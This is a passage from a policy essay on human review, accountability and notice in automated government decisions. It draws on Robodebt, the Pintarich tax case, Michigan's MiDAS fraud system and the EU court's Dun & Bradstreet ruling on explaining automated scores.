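The trial doesn't directly compare the teams with software working alone, because letting software decide would have been legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead use modelling to estimate that the teams with the score would have done better than the software alone. The social workers were also making the decision themselves rather than checking one the software had already made. Agencies may get more from officials by giving them useful information at the start than by asking them to approve a finished result.

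Language models can also help with checking, at least when people can see the evidence. In Los Angeles, a company that buys unpaid debts can win a court case by default if the debtor doesn't respond, and only 6% of debtors do. Court attorneys therefore have to check the company's paperwork without help from the debtor. They spend about four minutes on each case, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

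Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved. The court should have rejected the claim entirely in 4% of cases, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the company to amend its paperwork first in 32%. The research assistants who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case, so the four minutes the court spent on each were probably too few.

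The researchers then built an assistant that checks a file against each requirement and highlights the passages behind its recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. For requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the results may differ in a courthouse.

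The students could check each recommendation against the file, while the food stamp caseworkers saw a suggestion and had no way to look up the rule. This probably matters, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Worledge and colleagues also cite a study of 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant text cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone gave no benefit.

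### Designing a better review

An agency can ask officials for their own judgement before they see the software's suggestion. Green, despite his doubts about oversight, cites experiments in which people used software better when they had to reach a preliminary decision first. In the tenant's case, the officer would read her file and write down whether he thought her income was too high before seeing the software's result. If his answer differed from the software's, he would have to find out why.

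This partly answers Froude's objection that people can't judge independently once they have seen the output. But if the officer receives only proposed suspensions, he already knows what the software concluded, so the agency would need to mix in cases where the software would continue the payments. The agency would also lose much of the time it bought the software to save, so this design makes most sense for adverse decisions.

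Sending officials fewer cases can help more than asking them to try harder. Suppose that a check for old or conflicting records picks out 200 of the 1,000 cases, and that these include 80 of the 100 mistakes. At the same rates as before, officials would correct 24 of the 80 mistakes and wrongly overturn 6 of the 120 correct results. The total number of mistakes would fall from 100 to 82, whereas reviewing every case raised it to 115. Officials would also have five times as long for each case, so they might catch more mistakes.

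However, nobody looks at the other 800 cases, which still contain 20 mistakes. The agency should have officials check a random sample of them, partly to find out whether the referral rule misses a whole category of error. The Los Angeles court assistant flags files that probably contain defects, but Worledge and colleagues haven't tested whether staff could safely skip the rest.

An agency can also test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their queue, much as Gosciak and colleagues planted wrong suggestions. The cases should be closed or fictional, so that nobody loses a payment because of the test. They should also be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert.

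Estimating how often reviewers catch mistakes takes a fair number of planted mistakes. If a team's true catch rate is 30%, a test with 20 planted mistakes could easily give a result anywhere from 10% to 50%. With about 80, the likely range narrows to between 20% and 40%. An agency can pool a whole team's results over several months, but five test cases are too few to judge one officer.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the software's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, recommends providing that guidance and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

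### Dignity and legitimacy

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Many of the policies in Green's survey appeal to human rights and dignity, and a tenant who may lose her home can reasonably want somebody to hear her explanation even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. Some decisions also depend on ethical questions or personal circumstances that the rules don't cover, and counting errors can't show whether an official was right to be merciful where the law allowed it.

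This is a good argument for letting the tenant speak to someone before the agency stops her payments, but a poor one for having an officer check her file for a minute, since she gets no hearing and may never know he was involved.

The argument that human review makes decisions more legitimate is riskier. If people accept a decision more readily because an official took part, an agency gains from including one whether or not the official corrects anything. Green rightly sees this as a danger, because the public may then tolerate software it would otherwise have rejected. He adds that even perfect reviewers wouldn't justify using software that violates people's rights.

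An agency can avoid much of this confusion by stating what each review is for. It should have to show that reviews meant to correct errors do so, and it should check that people get a hearing in reviews meant to provide one.

### What to measure before relying on reviewers

A policy should require a trial before an agency counts human review as a safeguard against errors. The agency would compare the software with unaided officials on past cases, as described earlier, and also test officials using the software. The officials should be the people who will review the real cases, working with their normal caseload and screens.

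An agency that leaves out the officials who work alone can't tell how much the software influences the others, because some people would have made the same mistake anyway. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted predictions, calculated how often participants who never saw the AI's recommendations happened to agree with the wrong ones and disagree with the correct ones. If 40% of unaided officials make the same mistake as the software and 70% of assisted officials do, the software probably accounts for the extra 30 percentage points.

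The agency should report:

- how often the software is wrong in the kinds of case that officials will review
- what share of those mistakes officials correct
- what share of correct results they overturn
- how many of their errors leave someone wrongly refused or suspended, and how many leave someone wrongly paid
- whether any of these figures differ between the main groups of people affected
- how many minutes officials spend on each case

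The policy should also say in advance what happens if the reviewers do badly. If most of their changes are wrong, and the changes don't spare enough people from serious harm to outweigh the errors, the agency should redesign the review and repeat the trial. Until the review passes, the agency should treat the decisions as automated when it applies its sorting rule. For adverse decisions that depend on judgement, that would usually mean having officials decide the cases without the software.

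One trial isn't enough, because people change how they use software once it becomes routine. When caseworkers in Los Angeles tried a chatbot in their real work for 14 weeks, their use of it tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. An agency should repeat the trial a few months after launch and again whenever it changes the software or the caseload.

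## Who answers for the decision within the agency

Reviewers will miss some mistakes, so an agency also needs people who answer for the process that produces the decisions. The officer who reads a tenant's file can continue her rent supplement, but he can't switch off the software, refund everyone it has wrongly charged or ask Parliament to amend the Act.

Stats NZ recommended organisational accountability in 2018, but sharing responsibility across an agency can easily leave no one responsible in practice. An agency can avoid this by assigning specific duties to individual office-holders and keeping a record of what each of them signed.

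### Six assignments

The *nominated decision-maker* is the office-holder whom the law treats as having made the system's decisions. The *business owner* answers for the process inside the agency, as in New Zealand's Standard. Other people should approve the launch, accept the remaining risk, advise on the law and check the results. An agency could divide the work like this:

| Role | What they sign | What follows if they are wrong |
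|---|---|---|
| Nominated decision-maker | The list of decisions the system may make in their name | They must defend the decision before a court or tribunal, or replace it |
| Business owner | The rules, settings and letter templates, and a yearly statement of known faults | They must find everyone affected and put the decisions right, and they lose the role if they hid the fault |
| Approver | Permission to launch, after reading the legal advice and trial results | They must reconsider the permission and record why they gave it |
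| Risk-holder | Each remaining risk, with a maximum error rate and an expiry date | They must pause the process once errors pass the maximum |
| Legal adviser | Final written advice on the process as built | They must correct the advice and send it straight to the approver |
| Checking body | A report on whether practice matches what the others signed | It must bring in someone new to repeat the check |

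The business owner usually wants the system to launch and may have promised savings from it, so somebody else should approve it and accept the risks. In New Zealand, the business owner accepts them.

A risk-holder can reasonably accept that one suspension in 500 will be wrong, if the agency can find and repay the people affected. The risk that the suspensions may be illegal is different, because the agency has no right to take that chance with other people's money. Lawyers are rarely certain, though, so a policy needs a threshold for legal doubt. The agency shouldn't launch a process that its legal adviser thinks is probably unlawful. If the adviser is unsure, the agency should get an outside opinion or ask Parliament for clear authority.

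The penalties should be mainly for hiding faults. An official who expects the same punishment for reporting a fault as for hiding it has a good reason to keep quiet.

### The office-holder the law names

In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts federal laws and advises agencies on what to ask for in them. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), an agency needs express authority in legislation before a system can make a decision under an Act. The Act must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, as having "ultimate responsibility for the decision". Drafters usually do this by providing that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. The person is typically the minister, the department's secretary or the chief executive.

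Suppose an Act lets a department's secretary suspend rent supplements and allows a computer to do it on the secretary's behalf. When the software stops a tenant's payments, the law treats the secretary as having stopped them. The tenant can therefore challenge it as the secretary's decision, and the department can't defend itself by arguing that nobody there had considered her case.

OPC also allows the nominee to be "the entity itself" if the agency has its own legal personality, which seems inconsistent with the requirement for a natural person. The tenant still has someone to sue, but it is unclear which official has to explain the suspension.

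The previous version of the note, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), divided responsibility more finely. The Act had to specify who could arrange for a system to be used, and usually who controlled it. These could be different people, such as a minister and a secretary. Whoever arranged for the system's use would normally have to take reasonable steps to ensure that it made only decisions a person could validly make. OPC also expected the Act to let that person replace a decision that wasn't "the correct or preferable one".

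The March 2026 version leaves out most of this and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for current requirements. An agency writing its own policy would do well to keep the older detail, especially the power to replace a decision. A statement on independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) gives an example of what happens without that power. Chaney complains that for most of a year an algorithm made the final decisions on older Australians' aged care funding and nobody could override it. She says the government's eventual fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". That is a much harder test for an older person to meet than "correct or preferable".

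### A letter that nobody decided to send

If an agency has not nominated a decision-maker, an official-looking letter may turn out not to contain a decision. This happened to Joseph Pintarich, whose case the Federal Court of Australia decided in 2018 (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*).

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72 (all sums in this section are Australian dollars). About $335,000 of this was interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich, but the two men understood the discussion differently. Celantano's note records that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

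Celantano then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, in a deputy commissioner's name, agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this figure as including interest. Celantano didn't read it before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

If the letter was binding, it had saved Pintarich about $318,000. But in May 2016, the office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and couldn't decide again.

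All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle everything, but the taxpayer lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that only a more senior officer could waive so much.

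Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. In his view, it made no difference that a template had produced the words. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, got it back with a mistake and signed it without checking, the letter would still have been a decision. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the payment deadline in the letter while disowning the sentence about interest.

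The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this. Huggins (2018) doubted it too in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, citing a 2017 count of 29 provisions that already let computers make decisions for federal officials. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Pintarich's lawyers tried to add arguments that the letter was a contract, or that the office couldn't go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because the lawyers hadn't raised them at the trial. The ruling therefore leaves them undecided, and another taxpayer might succeed with them.

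A provision of the kind OPC recommends would close the gap the majority found, because it would create a decision without anyone having to think about it. But it might not have helped Pintarich, because it might not have covered waivers of interest. Waiving interest can depend on whether a waiver would be "fair and reasonable", and legislators are wary of letting a computer make that sort of judgement.

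An agency's own policy can more simply protect people who receive mistaken letters. The business owner should sign off every template, and the agency should stand by a letter that favours the recipient unless the recipient should have noticed the mistake. This would sometimes cost money, but the agency is better placed than a taxpayer to check its templates.

The majority's reasoning also means that if software sends someone a demand and no official has reached a conclusion, the recipient may have no decision to appeal, unless a statute says otherwise.

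### Australia's unfinished statute

As of December 2026, Australia has no general federal statute on automated decisions. A Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider one, and the government accepted or agreed in principle to all the commission's numbered recommendations, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

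In November 2025 OPC described the planned law as a set of standard provisions that other Acts would apply whenever they allowed automation, so Parliament would not have to write new safeguards each time. But in July 2026 the government was still announcing that it would develop a framework, led by the Attorney-General (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

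Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, require a human override for high-risk systems, and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. It was still before Parliament in late November. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

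Parliament hasn't waited for the general law before allowing more automation. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme for enabling automated decisions "with so few safeguards". The bill passed in August, as reported by Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, a scheme begun in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Its central method was *income averaging*, which took a person's income for a whole year from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights. The government abandoned this method in November 2019.

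Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A person can earn $100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A graduate claims it for 13 fortnights while looking for work, and correctly reports no earnings. She then stops claiming and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 a fortnight. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

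| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of $5,850 because it moves half her wages into months when she had none.

Averaging can also produce a false debt for someone who claims all year. A casual worker who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due no benefit for the first and $500 for the second. His average income is $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle him to only $50 for each. He therefore appears to owe $400 for every four weeks, even though he reported all his earnings.

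Income averaging is reliable only when earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, who analysed Robodebt data for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that this was unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours. The method was a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about it in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

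An average that doesn't match someone's reported income is a good reason to make inquiries. Compliance officers were responsible for investigating such discrepancies and contacting the people involved until software took over in the online phase of Robodebt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". People had to disprove the agency's figure themselves, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

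By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A team of officers checking payslips could never have worked that fast, and the agency should have taken that as a warning.

### The legal advice

Australian social security law didn't allow the government to establish a debt from an average alone. Some officials knew this was a problem before the scheme started.

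The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In late 2014 its staff advised that averaging didn't fit the law and that the plan would need new legislation. In 2015 the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, proposed the scheme as a budget measure, and Cabinet approved it based on papers stating that no legislation was needed.

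The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later examined how that happened and found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in early 2017, after heavy public criticism, that could have exposed the 2014 advice. But the NACC found that Serena Wilson, who was a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman (Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

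In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging alone couldn't lawfully establish a debt. The department left it as a draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year, until a Federal Court case ended it in late 2019.

The division of work made it easy for each group to rely on another. Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme under legislation that Social Services was responsible for. Social Services accepted assurances from Human Services about how the scheme would work. The tax office supplied annual income figures, which were accurate for its own purposes. Ministers relied on the departments. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed the departments' shortcomings for Morrison not realising that the advice was misleading.

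### What it cost and who answered for it

The government's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the number at 453,000, and the prime minister's office has referred to more than 500,000 victims. SBS reports links between the scheme and multiple suicides.

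The Australian Greens cite early suggestions that the scheme would save $1.5 billion, and a Royal Commission finding that it cost the government a net $565 million.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a $1.8 billion settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a later claim, Knox. Parliament then had to pass a law to exempt the Knox payments from income tests, and the law received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, compensation for an unlawful benefit debt might have reduced someone's benefit.

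Findings against individuals took much longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC in July 2023. The NACC announced in June 2024 that it wouldn't investigate (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*), but it opened an investigation in April 2025. Its March 2026 report found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

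The NACC didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during the investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. The Public Service Commissioner had separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials broke the public service's code of conduct.

An official finding therefore came more than a decade after Social Services was misled. A penalty that far off probably has little influence on a manager who has to meet a savings target this year.

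### Which assignment would have stopped it

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automation. One is that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people could seek review, departments would explain their automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules. The other is that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

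These measures would probably have exposed averaging sooner, because any expert who saw the formula could have worked out the graduate's case in a few minutes. But they mostly apply after a scheme has launched. The recommendations on budget papers and legal advice are more relevant to stopping an unlawful scheme before it starts. The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted every new proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, with any legal advice on that point attached to the versions that go to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. It also wanted the proposal to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor had reviewed the advice and agreed with it.

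The legal adviser is therefore the strongest candidate. If a lawyer outside the project had been required to sign final advice on averaging, and had sent it directly to Cabinet, the scheme would probably not have started in 2015 without new legislation. Sending it directly matters because the 2014 advice did not stop the scheme. An agency that lets the project team summarise the legal advice on its own project relies on that team's honesty.

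The advice also has to be final. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that within three months of receiving draft advice, the department should either have it finalised or record why it had not. Under that rule, someone would have had to take responsibility for a decision to leave the 2018 opinion unfinished.

A nominated decision-maker would have made little difference without that advice. Huggins notes that Parliament had already authorised computers to make certain decisions in the social services portfolio. Attributing a decision to an official also does not ensure that the official checks the calculations.

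Appointing a business owner might have made things worse, because Withnell, the general manager of business integrity at Human Services, would have been a natural choice. The scheme did have an approver, but Cabinet approved it on the basis of misleading papers. A risk-holder could have stopped the scheme only if the agency's policy ruled out accepting a legal risk, whereas under a rule like New Zealand's, a senior official might have accepted the risk by signing for it.

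The Ombudsman acted as a checking body but depended on what officials disclosed. The Robodebt Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. A checking body inside an agency needs the same access, and should be able to open the legal files itself without asking the business owner which ones are relevant.

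Tribunals were another source of warnings. By 2017 tribunal members were setting aside averaged debts in individual cases, while the scheme kept issuing them to other people. The commission recommended that both departments have a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials. An agency could also require the nominated decision-maker to either change the method behind a decision or appeal if a tribunal rejects that method.

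### Whether naming one person is a formality

A secretary who is legally responsible for 20,000 letters a week would have to read about nine a minute, and do nothing else, to get through them all. It is reasonable to suspect that an official named in a statute is responsible in name only.

It still works as a legal device, because the tenant can challenge her suspension even if the secretary has never heard of her. Pintarich's case shows how much that can matter.

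Whether making the secretary answerable for the decisions also makes him careful depends on what else the policy requires. Nobody can answer for 20,000 letters individually, but one person can know whether the method is lawful, how often it gives the wrong answer, and what staff and tribunals have complained about. The policy should require the agency to give the secretary this information at fixed intervals, because if he never receives the error rate, he can truthfully say that he didn't know it. It should also require him to respond in writing each time and give him the power to pause the system.

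An agency can check whether a nomination is a formality by looking at what the nominee has done. If hundreds of people have successfully challenged the system's decisions in three years, and the nominee has never asked a question or changed anything, the nomination is little more than a formality.

But the objection is right about punishment. A corruption inquiry looks for deliberate wrongdoing, and most of the people who let a bad system continue have only failed to ask questions about it. An agency needs milder and quicker consequences for such failures, such as taking the system away from its business owner or recording the failure in a performance review. People also leave, and the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended allowing disciplinary declarations against former officials and agency heads. A dated signature makes it much easier to establish who was responsible at the time.

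### Blame at the front line

Responsibility can also shift to lower-level staff, as it did after the wrongful arrest in Detroit. This can be unfair. Celantano, for example, could be blamed for not reading the letter, but he testified that the system generated it and sent it from another place, and that he hadn't seen it when it was created. The software also didn't let him change the text or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*.

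The officer should answer for the details he typed in, because he could control them. Whoever controlled the template should answer for the sentence about interest, which no officer could remove. An agency can apply this rule generally by asking, for each possible error, who could have seen it and who could have changed it. If the officer could do neither, the business owner should answer for the error.

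This shouldn't excuse an officer who has the tenant's payslip on his screen and ignores it. But officers often notice faults they have no power to fix, as with New Zealand's winter payments. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to review and respond to it.

The agency should log each warning about the legality or accuracy of a system, send it to both the legal adviser and the business owner, and set a deadline for a signed reply. An officer who raises a fault this way has met their duty, and whoever signs the reply is responsible for what happens next.

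### Suppliers and the choices they make

According to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Anderson, Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025), agencies buy most of these systems from commercial providers. A supplier can be liable to the agency under a contract, but the agency still has to answer to the tenant, who has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name.

When an agency buys software, it may also adopt policy choices made by the vendor. Suppose a department buys a product that compares tenants' declared incomes with tax records. By default, it treats a tax record as current for 12 months, flags any gap above $20 a week, and gives people 14 days to reply. A $20 threshold might flag 1,800 of 10,000 tenants, and a $100 threshold only 400. The threshold determines whether the other 1,400 have to prove their income, and an engineer who has never read the Act may have chosen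 it.

Lawyers and MPs could have examined those numbers if the department had put them in a regulation, but as defaults in a product they may go unexamined. Before launch, the supplier should therefore list every setting that can change an outcome, and the business owner should choose a value for each and sign it. An update that changes a value should need a new signature.

The contract has to give the agency enough access to do this. Anderson describes two state cases in which people sought information about outside systems, one for behavioural interviews and the other for calculating private rental subsidies. In both, the review body ruled that the agency didn't "hold" the information explaining how the system worked, because the supplier had it. People who wanted to challenge the results therefore couldn't use freedom of information law to get that information.

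An agency in that position may be unable to explain its own decisions, even to its own staff. Its contracts should give it copies of the rules, test results and decision logs, the right to show them to a court or an auditor, and the ability to switch the system off without the supplier's permission. If a supplier refuses these terms because its method is commercially secret, the agency should buy something else for decisions that can stop a person's income.

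Consultants also need a clear assignment. In 2017 the Department of Human Services hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with Robodebt's operational problems, according to the NACC. The debts were unlawful, so fixing those problems would have helped the department issue unlawful debts more efficiently. Any outside review of a troubled system should include the system's legal basis in its terms, or state plainly that the reviewers were not asked to consider it.

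## Notice, reasons and the right to human review

An agency can assign all these duties properly and still leave the tenant without knowing why her rent supplement stopped. She gets only a letter and will never meet the business owner or read the legal advice, so a policy has to cover what goes into that letter and what happens when she replies.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that agencies must design from the start for *contestability*, people's ability to challenge a decision effectively. Michigan's automated accusations of benefit fraud showed that a formal right of appeal isn't enough.

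### How MiDAS accused people

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. A 2020 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how it turned a discrepancy in someone's records into a debt:

1. MiDAS noticed that an employer's wage records didn't fit what a person had claimed, and sent the person a questionnaire.
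2. The person had 10 days to answer online, or 14 on paper.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the person had committed fraud on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and then intercepted their tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

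Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. The agency also sometimes averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a version of the mistake made in Robodebt.

Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013 and chose to get her notices online. In May 2014 an official opened a fraud case because a former employer said she had quit voluntarily, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account. She didn't answer. A year later the agency billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread, since she was no longer claiming benefits. Ignoring the messages may have been careless, but it isn't evidence that she lied about leaving a job.

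The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she had left. It charged her a penalty of $22,702 and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Her case is less clear-cut because she conceded that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake, and later signed a settlement admitting fraud. Still, she had no real chance to explain the mistake before the agency took her money.

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. The following month, the US Department of Labor told it that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud, which requires a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

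### The warning

If the software is about to stop the tenant's payments, the department should first write to tell her which fact is in doubt, where it came from, what will happen if she doesn't reply, and by when. She lost her job in March, so "Our records show that you earn $1,150 a week" gives her a specific error to correct, unlike a general question about whether she has reported all her income.

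Michigan's questionnaire failed this test. An older version had included some facts about the allegation and a warning that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud. The new version left out both, although a consulting firm had advised the agency to make the accusation clearer. In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms didn't adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

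The Netherlands may make such warnings a more general duty. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025) describes a bill to amend the country's General Administrative Law Act, which currently exempts many tax and benefit decisions from the duty to hear people first. The bill would require agencies to hear someone before making a financial decision that the person couldn't foresee and that would probably significantly affect their spending power. Stopping the tenant's rent supplement would seem to qualify.

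A policy also has to define how an agency treats a person who doesn't reply to a notice. Before acting, the agency should try a second channel, such as a phone call, and it should treat returned mail as an undelivered notice. If the person still doesn't reply, the agency should record only the lack of a reply and not presume dishonesty.

### The decision and the reasons for it

If the department goes ahead, its letter should tell the tenant that software made the decision. Landau and colleagues would also have agencies tell people when software was only part of the process.

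An agency should take this statement from the system's log. In Mendyk's case, a state witness concluded that an official had made the fraud findings. But the log showed the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The reasons are the most important part of the letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making: Better Practice Guide* (2025), written for Australian agencies, warns that a printout of the outcome isn't enough. A statement of reasons should normally set out the decision, the findings on the important facts and the evidence for them, why the agency preferred this outcome to the alternatives, the legal power and test it applied, and how to challenge the result. The letter can leave out long calculations if the agency records them and provides them on request.

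For the tenant, a usable reason could be quite short:

> We have stopped your rent supplement from 4 June. You can get it only if you earn less than $900 a week (section 12). We used an income of $1,150 a week, from your tax record for last year. If you earn less now, send us a recent payslip or a letter from your former employer. Our software made this decision, and no official has looked at your case.

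She can check every part of this. The income figure may be out of date, the department may have confused her with someone else, or section 12 may have an exception for people who have just lost a job. She also knows which document would change the result. "You no longer meet the income requirements" would be equally true, but it would give her little to check or act on.

The department can test a draft letter cheaply by showing it to people who receive the supplement and asking what they would send in reply. If many of them don't know, the department should rewrite the letter.

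The Dutch bill would require reasons to be comprehensible, meaning that they use plain language and let the reader understand how the agency reached its decision. The government's notes on this article don't mention algorithms, which PONT Data&Privacy considers a missed opportunity. PONT reads the article to mean that an agency using an algorithm would have to explain how the algorithm works, and that a decision the agency couldn't explain intelligibly would be unlawful. The government told parliament in July 2025 that it wanted more research before making specific rules for algorithmic decisions.

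### When the reason is a score

The decision to refuse the tenant is easy to explain because it depends only on a rule and some facts about her. A statistical score is harder to explain because it also depends on how other people behaved in the past.

Suppose the department instead refuses anyone whose risk score reaches 60. The tenant gets 30 points for having had three addresses in two years, 25 for a gap in her employment records and 10 for a new bank account, which makes 65. If one of the addresses is a clerical error, she can challenge it. But if all the facts are right, she has very little to challenge, because the department has found only that she resembles people who turned out to be ineligible. She may have moved to get away from a violent partner, but the department hasn't made any specific accusation that this would answer.

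The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dealt with a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, to explain it. The information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

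An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data counted the same. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

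The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

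This is a sensible standard, because most people couldn't use a formula. But the agency has a lot of choice in which different data to use as its example. The tenant would have scored 55 without the new bank account. Suppose she would also have scored 55 with one fewer address. Both explanations are true, but a department that gave her only the one about the bank account would hide the address she could have shown to be wrong. A policy should therefore require the agency to list every fact that had a substantial effect on the score.

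The words "actually applied" also matter because the explanation CK received didn't match the result, and the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual result. An agency can reliably explain a decision only if it can rerun it, so Landau and colleagues want agencies to keep records of each version of the system, including the model's parameters.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this argument must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

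The judgment covers automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and people have to ask for the explanation. An agency should send the explanation with the decision, since someone who has just lost her rent money may not know she can ask for it. A good explanation of a score doesn't show that the score is accurate in her case. It would be safer to use scores only to choose which cases to check, and to refuse people only for reasons an official can state as a rule and a set of facts.

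### Getting the decision changed

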